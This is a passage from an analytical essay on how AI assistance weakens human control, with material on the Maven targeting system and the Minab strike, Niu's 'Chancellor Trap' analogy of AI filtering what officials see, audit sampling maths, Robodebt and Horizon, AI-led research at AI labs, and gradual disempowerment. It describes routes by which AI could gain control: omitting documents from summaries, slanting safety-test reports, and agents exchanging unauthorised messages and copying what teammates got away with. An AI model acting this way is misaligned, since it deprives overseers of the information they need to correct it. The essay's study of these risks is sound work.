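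One compromise is to send her only the doubtful files. If 34 files contained six of the day's eight errors, she could catch most of the errors. But somebody has to select those files, and the easiest way is to let the AI system do it. The system will not flag a file as doubtful when it is confidently wrong about it, so she would not see that file. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not just on how competent the reviewers are.

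This difference between what the official has to approve and what she can check is often called the verification gap. Better AI would narrow it in one respect, since she would have fewer errors to miss, but she would also get less practice at spotting them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system they know is usually right, and concludes that helping them judge it well is not straightforward. If the method itself is unlawful, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments, checking each file against that method will not reveal the problem.

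### Maven and the school in Minab

The targeting system Maven has become the best-known real example of a human approving what AI helped to prepare. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven, which runs on Palantir software, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. By O'Connor's count, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat.

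A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because many people worked at once and analysts had put some sites on target lists long before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes are therefore bound to happen.

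Senior officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Accounts conflict on the role of Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

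Accounts also conflict on what went wrong in Minab. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed human analysts. The school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, which had probably been on an American target list that people had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Human reviewers would have checked the target again in the day or two before the strike, but their information was outdated, so they had little reason to doubt the target.

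Later reports put more of the blame on how the military used its systems:

- In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence again.
- In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review. It reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system.
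- In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the role of AI remains unsettled.

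Even if Petraeus and Amodei are right that a human decided, that person may have had little control over the decision. On most accounts, the site had become a school but the reviewers' information had not been updated, so their approval could not take the most important fact into account. This would be true whether or not the old information came from an AI system. Minab is therefore strong evidence that a final human approval is a weak safeguard, but it does little to show that AI had taken over the decision.

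Feldstein's main criticism is that the military uses these systems mostly to generate as many targets as possible, while nobody uses them to ask whether more strikes will bring victory. In July the American commander in the region reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

AI might also have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It is unclear how much this will help. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, regardless of whether a human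 or a machine decides. Without that check, nobody can know whether the tools are making things better or worse.

### Changing the decider's mind

AI could also influence a decision by changing the beliefs of the person who approves it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat manipulation as a way of losing control, because a manipulated person responds to another party's reasons instead of their own.

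In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Covert persuasion seems to be much harder than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

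This is reassuring about manipulation by open argument. People can notice such an argument, look for the other side and ask who is making it, though judging by the 21 points, many of them still seem to give way. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close vote if a chatbot had enough users. But we can't learn much from the experiment about an official with 400 files. Its participants already had views on the policy, while she has no view about file 212 until she reads the summary. An AI system would not need to persuade her, because it could leave a letter out of the summary.

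### When advice increases control

If control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, good advice from AI can increase it. A court that wants to reject unlawful debt claims but approves every claim has little control over the outcome, even if all its staff are human. If an AI assistant helps the staff find the unlawful claims, they have more control than before, even though they read less themselves. So people would not necessarily have more control if they stopped taking advice from AI.

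In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the assistant helped students most when they had to search many pages for a particular fact. They judged the date of the last payment correctly in 88% of cases with the assistant and 78% without it. Once the assistant had pointed to the right passage, a student could check the date quickly. The assistant helped less when students had to reason about what the pages said. Some cases lacked proper evidence of who had owned the debt, and students caught only half of these defects with or without the assistant.

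An AI system's advice therefore increases a person's control when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and when the person can check it against something other than the system's own account. The person must also be able to refuse the advice without causing a disaster, which the minister could not easily do on a Friday in a cold week. It also helps if the person and the system tend to make different mistakes. The students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

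People must also remain free to choose which question the AI answers. The Los Angeles assistant checks requirements that lawyers and judges chose, and several judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules that they could hardly enforce by hand. AI would widen the court's choice of policies by making that reading practical. It would narrow the choice if the software were too expensive to change when the judges changed their minds, a problem that Worledge and colleagues do not resolve.

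How much control the staff have depends largely on how the court uses the time that AI saves. It could spend that time on the difficult cases, which would give the staff more control. Or it could do the same four minutes' work in three and employ fewer people, which would leave the staff no more time to catch the assistant's mistakes than they had to catch the creditors'. Whoever sets the budget and the daily quota usually makes that choice, not the person who signs the judgments.

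## Control of bureaucratic organisations

Organisations use documents, such as daily quotas, to direct people who have never met whoever wrote them. In a hypothetical national pensions agency with 9,000 caseworkers in 300 offices, someone at headquarters changes one sentence in the staff manual so that rent from a lodger counts as income. Within a month, caseworkers across the country are reducing pensions, the payments system is sending out smaller sums, and debt collectors are writing to widows who let a spare room. Few of the staff know who wrote the sentence. They apply it because it reached them through the usual channel and applying the manual is their job.

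Controlling an organisation like this allows a wider range of actions than controlling a machine such as a pump, because an organisation can do almost anything that people can do, such as evict a tenant, vaccinate a village or fight a war. It also affects more cases than preparing single decisions, because a rule applies to thousands of cases, including some that nobody has thought of yet. An AI system that could insert its own rules into the manual would direct the work of 9,000 people without having to persuade, pay or threaten any of them.

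Max Weber explained in *Economy and Society* (1922) why the people at the top often struggle to control a bureaucracy. Officials have technical training and know what is in the files, which they tend to keep to themselves, while their political master is an amateur. Weber's example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose orders to abolish serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. But Weber also observed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest carry on as before.

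Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and AI pioneer, argued that because nobody can read every report or compare every option, people settle for a solution that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Organisations help by dividing up the work and directing each person's attention to a small part of it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe this as compression. A form, a category or a statistic leaves out most of a situation so that someone higher up can deal with it.

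People can profit from what a summary leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crop, mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt the owners were robbing them but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. An AI system that decided what went into a ministry's summaries would have a similar opportunity, and the people who lost out might find it even harder to say why.

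### The lawyer in the savannah

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI will gain power mainly by working inside bureaucratic organisations. In *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, Gardels reports Harari's answer to people who dismiss the danger because an AI system cannot mine metal or build a factory by itself. Harari says the best lawyer in the United States couldn't do so either. She would be weaker than any lion in the savannah, but inside the American legal system she is more powerful than all the world's lions together because she knows how to use that system.

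Harari generalised the argument in a lecture at Oxford, which Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026) condenses in Chinese. He argued that all intelligence depends on surroundings it did not create, and that a person on Mars would be as helpless as a chess program in a jungle. Over several thousand years, people have filled the world with laws, accounts and forms, which most people find tiring but which suit AI systems very well. Neely's *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)* (2026) summarises a later talk in Milan, where Harari added the example of a banker who cannot use an axe but can clear a forest by sending documents through the financial system.

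Harari argues that an AI system can remember every law and every transaction of a large bank, which no human lawyer or accountant can do. He therefore expects millions of AI bureaucrats to decide who gets a loan, a university place or a prison sentence. He doubts that anyone could switch them all off, since that would mean shutting down the hospitals, schools and armies that used them.

The lawyer example is a good reply to the objection that AI systems have no bodies. An AI system that works inside an organisation doesn't need to earn money and hire helpers in secret, because the organisation already employs people who can help. But the example leaves out most of what gives a lawyer her power. She has a licence, a client has authorised her to act, and the judge has to hear her. The example also leaves out the opposing lawyer, who is usually working to defeat her. A law professor may know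 far more and still have no right to speak in the case. Knowledge gives an AI system power over an organisation only if people give the system a position, or if someone who holds a position relies on it.

Neely calls Harari's forecasts speculative but keeps a narrower claim, which is roughly that a system has institutional power once an organisation connects its outputs to decisions, money and permissions, whatever people call it. One can check this in any company by asking what the system can start without human approval.

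Harari's 2024 description of AI systems as "idiots", each brilliant in one narrow field, is out of date. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could draft a regulation, write the software that applied it and answer the complaints. This makes his conclusion more worrying, because the pensions agency, the firm that audits it and the tribunal that hears appeals against its decisions might all use copies of one model.

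Harari also thinks dictators have particular reason to fear AI. He says in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Where one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the state. A dictator who gives AI a central place in the government brings in a subordinate he may be unable to control.

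### How officials governed the emperor

A subordinate can also gain control without removing the ruler. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains how, using the history of imperial China. The emperor could overrule anyone, but he could not see what was happening across a huge territory or read everything sent to him. He kept formal authority, while effective control moved to the people who handled his information. Niu describes one method from each of three dynasties.

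In 207 BC Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and told the emperor that it was a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept quiet, some agreed with the chancellor, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. He had used the deer to find out who would contradict him, and by prosecuting them he showed everybody else the danger of doing so. The emperor could still give orders, but his officials would no longer risk telling him the truth.

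Niu compares this with training language models on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. The comparison is rather loose, because a flattering model is more like the officials who said "horse", and its users have taught it to flatter them. Niu's better parallel is an employee who works with an AI system. If she overrides it and makes a mistake, she takes the blame for ignoring an advanced tool, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to its usual reliability. She therefore has a reason to defer to the system even though nobody has threatened her.

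After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to reach their military commanders faster than the civil service allowed, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to send some reports ahead and hold others back, and they seldom needed to falsify anything. If a report of a famine reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign, he had made that decision without considering the famine. Many AI systems now play a similar role when they search an archive and pass only the closest matches to a language model. The user sees the documents that the system selected but not the ones ranked just below them.

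In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself, which left him with far more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries began to read the incoming documents and propose a reply to each. The emperor could approve the reply or write his own, but writing his own meant working out the whole matter himself. According to the official history of the dynasty, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Niu sees the same temptation to accept a ready-made draft in *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit of 2023 in which a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up each case would have taken the lawyer much longer than accepting fluent text.

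The pensions agency could adopt all three methods without noticing. An AI system drafts the changes to the manual and decides which complaints the director reads, and any caseworker who departs from its recommendation must explain why on a form. The system gains control because using it saves everyone time, even if it has no goals of its own. Niu stresses that modern officials mostly accept this arrangement willingly.

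Historically, formal authority has not always become an empty ceremony. Zhao Gao soon seized power in the ordinary way, by forcing the emperor to kill himself. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful of the Ming secretaries, dominated the government for ten years, but after he died in 1582 the emperor stripped him of his titles and confiscated his family's property. An emperor who used his authority could still ruin the people who drafted his replies and find other scholars who could read the files. A pensions agency would be worse off if only one supplier's model could interpret its records and the staff who used to do the work had left.

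### Auditing two million decisions

The verification gap is much wider for a whole organisation than for one official who has to approve 400 files a day. Suppose the pensions agency uses an AI system to help decide two million claims a year, and the system gets one claim in 1,000 wrong for the same reason each time, which affects 2,000 people a year. If the agency's auditors check a random sample of *n* files, the probability that they include at least one of the errors is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

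| Files in the sample | Chance of finding at least one error | The same, if the auditor recognises one error in four | Work for one auditor at 14 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 5% | 6 days |
| 5,000 | 99% | 71% | 146 days |

An audit of 200 files out of two million would probably miss a fault that harms 2,000 people every year. Even an audit that found one error might not reveal the fault, because a single wrong decision looks like an accident. A perfect auditor who read 5,000 files would have about an 88% chance of finding at least three errors, which might suggest a pattern. But a bigger sample does not help if the mistake lies outside the file. If the system never put a claimant's letter on file, an auditor who reads only the files will find nothing wrong, even if she reads every one.

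Human caseworkers presumably get more than one decision in 1,000 wrong, but they make different mistakes, so one office may approve a claim that another wrongly refused. A single model can make the same mistake about the same kind of person in all 300 offices. This is worse for those people, but it makes the mistake easier to find for anyone who knows which group to check. Suppose all the model's errors affect people who gave up work to care for a relative, and these carers make up 1% of claimants. One carer in ten then gets a wrong decision, and a sample of 50 carers' files would have an over 99% chance of including at least one error.

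Auditors usually learn from complaints and appeals that they should look at carers, so an agency that settles every complaint quickly and privately may lose its best way of finding its own mistakes.

Niu proposes four remedies. The system should record which documents it found but left out, with a reason for each, so that auditors can see whether one kind of letter is repeatedly omitted. Officials should have to wait and look at the evidence before they approve anything important. A safety team that does not answer to the developers should be able to block the system's release. Every important draft should come with a written case against it. The record of omitted documents is the most useful remedy, because it reveals errors that no ordinary audit would find. All four take time, and Niu doubts that companies under competitive pressure would accept the delays unless regulators or public buyers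 insisted.

### Ten countries and their recorded failures

Niu also looks for evidence that efficient administrations keep their failures out of public view, using data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu checks whether the AI Incident Database, which relies on public sources such as news reports, lists at least one AI failure. Niu then relates this to the country's score a year earlier on a United Nations index of online public services, comparing each country only with itself in other years to remove the effect of lasting differences between countries.

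The index runs from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability that the database listed any failure. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half as large as the effect. A second method gave a somewhat clearer result, but it used only six of the ten countries, because the other four had recorded failures either every year or never. Niu found no link between online services and the number of failures per head. *The Chancellor Trap* interprets the results as evidence that digital administration makes failures less visible without clearly reducing them.

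The obvious alternative explanation is that better-run governments have fewer failures. An administration that prevents mistakes and one that hides them will both have a clean record, and Niu accepts that the two can't be told apart from the data. The Robodebt scandal in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority's software treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, both happened in countries with excellent online services. These cases show that harm can build up despite a good score, but not how often this happens.

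The incident database also covers private companies, and better online government services are unlikely to stop newspapers from reporting a self-driving car crash. The result on failures per head is hard to interpret too. Niu describes it as applying only where a failure has been recorded, yet the analysis lists all 80 country-years, including some with none. The panel therefore adds little to the case for the Chancellor Trap, which depends mainly on the historical mechanisms and on particular scandals.

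### Robodebt and Horizon

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated method to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The method took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work. The government then told them they owed money unless they could prove otherwise. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people.

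Niu writes that the system silenced complaints and kept the Cabinet from learning what the policy was doing to people. The claim about complaints does not fit the record well. Campaigners and newspapers were publicising false debts by January 2017, and the national ombudsman reported on the scheme that April, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

The second half fits better, although the people who withheld information from the Cabinet were human. A Royal Commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. They left this advice out of the proposal they sent to the Cabinet, much as Tang eunuchs kept information from the emperor.

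The British case lasted longer. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software could make it look as if money was missing. The sub-postmasters, who ran the branches as small businesses, had to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

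The Horizon case shows how the verification gap affects people at the bottom of an organisation. There were hundreds of errors, but each sub-postmaster could see only one branch, and many who rang the helpline were told that nobody else was having trouble. Once they had found each other, a group of 555 took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in 2019 that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the sub-postmasters' convictions in 2024.

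Neither Robodebt nor Horizon was AI in the modern sense. Robodebt's central error was a division by 26, and Horizon was a bookkeeping program. Neither pursued a goal, so neither case was an AI takeover. Both show that large organisations can enforce the output of faulty software against thousands of innocent people for years, with the help of debt collectors, lawyers and judges. They also show that people inside the organisation may have reasons to defend the software, such as meeting a savings target or protecting the Post Office's reputation. A modern language model might well have flagged that averaging a year's income makes no sense for someone who worked for six months, but it could also have written every victim a polite, convincing letter defending a debt that was wrong.

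### Organisations that build AI

AI companies are among the first organisations in which AI does much of the skilled work. Nearly everything their researchers produce is text or code, so an AI system can read and change it directly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In October, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

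Anthropic counted the work that AI led, while Google DeepMind counted the changes that still required people. Together, the figures suggest that most of the work at both companies still depended on human direction, though the share led by AI at Anthropic was growing very fast. They also show that judging control by who writes the code would be misleading, because an engineer who decides what a program should do and tests it carefully may control it without writing any of the code.

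When an AI system leads a project, it may choose which experiments to run and which results to put in the summary. If the project is a safety test, the managers who decide whether to release a model may know little beyond that summary, which puts the system in much the same position as a Ming secretary. Anthropic's 26% estimate of its reliance on Claude has the same problem, because it is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

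People at these companies still decide what to train, how much to spend and what to release. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 showed that they could also stop their most advanced work for several days. The figures cannot show whether managers would still know when to stop once AI systems led most of the research and wrote most of the reports about it.

### Could AI replace a bureaucracy?

Some writers expect AI to remove the problem of disobedient officials. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) discusses how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of work, could change the state. One possibility it covers is a single vast system that would carry out every task an agency needs, quickly and without emotion. It also warns that such a state could become despotic or lose its legitimacy to private groups with powerful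 AI of their own. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive would be able to give an order and have up to millions of AI agents obey it at once.

Farrell thinks that such ideas helped to inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal administration. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (Programmable Mutter), he argues that anyone who believes that officials exist to carry out the leader's programme, and that general AI is close, will easily conclude that AI should do the job instead.

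Farrell and Shalizi reject this picture of both AI and bureaucracy. They see AI as a social technology, a way of reorganising relations among people, like markets and bureaucracies. A language model connects its users with the many people who wrote the text it learned from, even though each user seems to deal only with a machine. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) had already compared large models with markets and state bureaucracies, which also process information so that many people can coordinate.

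Farrell and Shalizi mainly argue that officials do much more than carry out orders. Officials have to choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. In the 1930s, an American job-creation agency had to balance stimulating the whole economy against helping unemployed people immediately. No calculation could settle that, because the dispute was about what the agency was for. Choices like this come up at every level of an organisation. Officials also coordinate by constantly adjusting to each other, much of which the people at the top never see. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI might automate some bureaucratic processes completely but cannot produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

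They add that all statistical models gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones. A human official who meets a strange case can use it to rethink the rule, while an algorithm may apply the old rule with great confidence. People will also try to manipulate whatever their superiors rely on. Chinese provincial officials learned to improve their growth figures when Beijing began to judge them by growth. If Beijing judged them by AI-written reports, they could have staff fill the files with documents that led the model to write favourably about them.

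This argument is convincing against the idea of a perfectly obedient machine state, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that people will stay in control. Even if nobody can find the best balance between two aims, human officials still choose some balance every day. An AI system could do the same, well or badly, and the agency would act on the result. Under the broad definition, AI takeover requires AI systems to make the most important decisions, but not to make them perfectly.

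Farrell and Shalizi also call it a "category error" to expect large models to develop into agents with motives of their own. The unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face are hard to reconcile with that view. People had set up the agents' tests, so a social explanation still accounts for part of what happened, but it is a stretch to describe the agents' exchanges as a relation among people. Agents can also adjust to each other. In Vaid's experiments, they quickly copied what their teammates had got away with, an unwelcome form of mutual adjustment that also occurs in ministries.

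The point about rare cases is harder to answer. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that no one had solved before, so they can deal with some kinds of novelty. But mathematicians can check a proof, while a carer with an unusual family history may have no way to show that the system got her case wrong. We need experiments to find out whether AI does worse than a tired official with 72 seconds per file, because general facts about statistical models can't settle the question.

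Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that AI-assisted bureaucracy will be harder to control than either its critics or its enthusiasts expect. If they are right, it would be less useful to a dictator than he might hope. Citizens might be no better off, because a system that nobody can steer precisely could still deny them their pensions. People could also fight over the system when none of them could say exactly what it was doing wrong.

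### Would AI make agencies easier to check?

The same technology might help outsiders monitor officials. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps to expand. He thinks bureaucracy allows a society to perceive, reason, decide and remember on a large scale, and that AI could improve all four functions. AI could also make an agency's reasoning easier to examine.

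Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, objects that this would give agencies more capacity but not better incentives. An agency's published reasoning may differ from the reasoning it used. If officials have already decided what they want, AI will help them write a longer and more impressive justification for it.

Broughel's main example is the American system in which agencies must invite public comments on a proposed regulation before they adopt it. This sometimes works well. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 government offices, almost all reported that comments had led to some substantive change. Broughel thinks this was partly because a detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. AI makes such comments easy for anyone to write. Even before generative AI, investigators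 found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on one 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake.

Broughel compares the likely result to the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only a low price for any of them, so people with good cars stop selling. If officials can no longer tell informed comments from machine-made ones, they may discount them all. People with useful knowledge would then stop writing, and the agency would learn less from the comments even though it received more text than ever.

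In a note published with the article, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help supply those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly.

This reply is stronger than it may look, because it does not require officials to be honest about their reasons. An outside body with its own AI system could go through all two million decisions, instead of only 200 or even 5,000 pension files, and notice that carers were doing unusually badly, whatever reasons the agency gave. The agency would have to hand over complete records, including the documents that its own system had left out. The outside body would also need a different model, because the same one might make the same mistakes. Somebody would then have to act on the findings. Australia's ombudsman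 reported on Robodebt without AI in April 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

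## From AI-run organisations to human disempowerment

Robodebt did end, because its victims could still take the government to court and ministers still obeyed the judges. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose this kind of influence over the state, the economy and culture as AI systems take over the work that people now do. Nobody would have to seize power. The argument has four premises:

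1. Competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI.
2. States and companies have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes, compliance and military service.
3. When people lose influence in the economy, in culture or in the state, they tend to lose it in the other two as well.
4. People will not take control back, or will be unable to.

If all four premises are true, people will have little influence over where their societies go, even if they still vote and own shares. But each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and mild versions of all four would lead to only a mild loss of influence.

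### Premise 1: competition replaces people

Imagine two freight companies that each earn €10 million a year with human managers. If one hands its planning to AI and the other does not, the first earns €14 million and the second €4 million. If both do, they cut their prices to compete and earn €8 million each. Each company is better off using AI whatever its rival does, so both switch, and both earn less than before. Their customers pay less, which is one reason few people would try to stop them.

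*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how such pressure could build up. AI systems begin by writing emails, then manage projects, and eventually run departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up, and people who try to oversee the systems mostly find that humans are too slow. Armed forces are under the same pressure, because a modern force without AI would lose to one that had it.

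Organisations often adopt AI more slowly than this account suggests. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, points out that AI agents are much less reliable than they are capable. Waymo spent more than a decade teaching its cars to drive before it opened its driverless taxi service to the public, and it started in suburbs of Phoenix with new roads and dependable sunshine. Public agencies can be slower still, partly because they face less competition. A pensions agency, for example, has no competitor that could put it out of business. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose AI system correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

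But slow adoption can lead to the same result. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. Skorburg thinks AI's unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now, but he expects organisations to overcome it mostly by rebuilding human work around AI, which worries him more than a rebellion does. For example, the pensions agency might stop accepting handwritten letters because its model misreads them. Although the agency has no competitor, the finance ministry wants it to cut costs.

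The law can remove this competitive pressure within a country. Aviation regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one or none. Countries have no regulator above them, so the premise is strongest for armed forces. The premise also doesn't cover owners. The freight companies replaced their managers, but their owners could still tell the AI to do something else. The argument therefore also has to explain why the people in charge would stop serving everybody else.

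### Premise 2: states serve the people they need

People influence a state deliberately when they vote or protest. According to Kulveit and colleagues, they also influence it because it cannot run without them. A government that relies on taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and fairly content, whoever wins the election. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever been able to do without people.

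Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, quote a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. It gives the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which includes AI systems, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and 40% of income goes to capital, the maximum is about 46%. If 90% goes to capital, the maximum falls below 10%, whereas many rich countries' governments now spend more than 40%.

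Irwin and colleagues suggest making up the difference with a surcharge on each "token", the small unit of text by which companies usually charge for using a model. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged a customer. This would raise money without making the government need its workers again. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. The token tax might be slightly better in this respect because it would apply only to final consumers, so the government would still need people with money to spend.

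#### Oil-rich states

Oil-dependent countries are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can get most of their income without taxing wages. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found little sign that oil had held democracy back.

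The effect on living standards is even less clear. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is not true of the two Gulf states. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens free healthcare and schooling, employ many of them, and do not tax their wages. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and benefits. Yet citizens of these countries have little say in how their rulers govern. Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until the emir suspended it in 2024. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them, especially if it fears a revolt, but it has less reason to give them a say.

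Norway has kept its prosperity and its democracy. It had universal suffrage by 1913, more than fifty years before it found large amounts of oil. It puts its oil income into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of that fund each year, so the government still relies mainly on ordinary taxes. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, and that a state can choose to keep depending on its citizens. A country with a large income from AI could make the same choice.

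Doing essential work is not enough to give people influence. Foreigners make up about nine-tenths of the workforce in Qatar and the Emirates, and neither economy could run without them, but they cannot vote, and the authorities can deport them if they strike. Slave owners also depended on the people they enslaved. People gain influence from their work only if they can refuse to do it, and they gain more if they can refuse together. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* states that societies have reliably served human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". These cases suggest that necessity is one of several reasons.

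#### Orders that people refuse

Even the Gulf monarchies test only part of the premise, because they still need human soldiers, police officers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior officials ignored his orders, although Weber thought that a bureaucracy would work for almost anyone who gained control of it. The central bank would not pay out money without an authorised signature, a general strike stopped the trains, and Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed the next day.

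Refusal can also fail to stop an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court jailed him, and his army went in without him. Most officials never refuse, and the officials who knew that Robodebt needed a change in the law kept this from the Cabinet. But rulers have to guess which orders their soldiers will carry out, and this restrains them even when nobody refuses. Kulveit and colleagues think an AI-enhanced security apparatus could hold off a revolution. If it no longer needed human soldiers, rulers would lose that restraint too.

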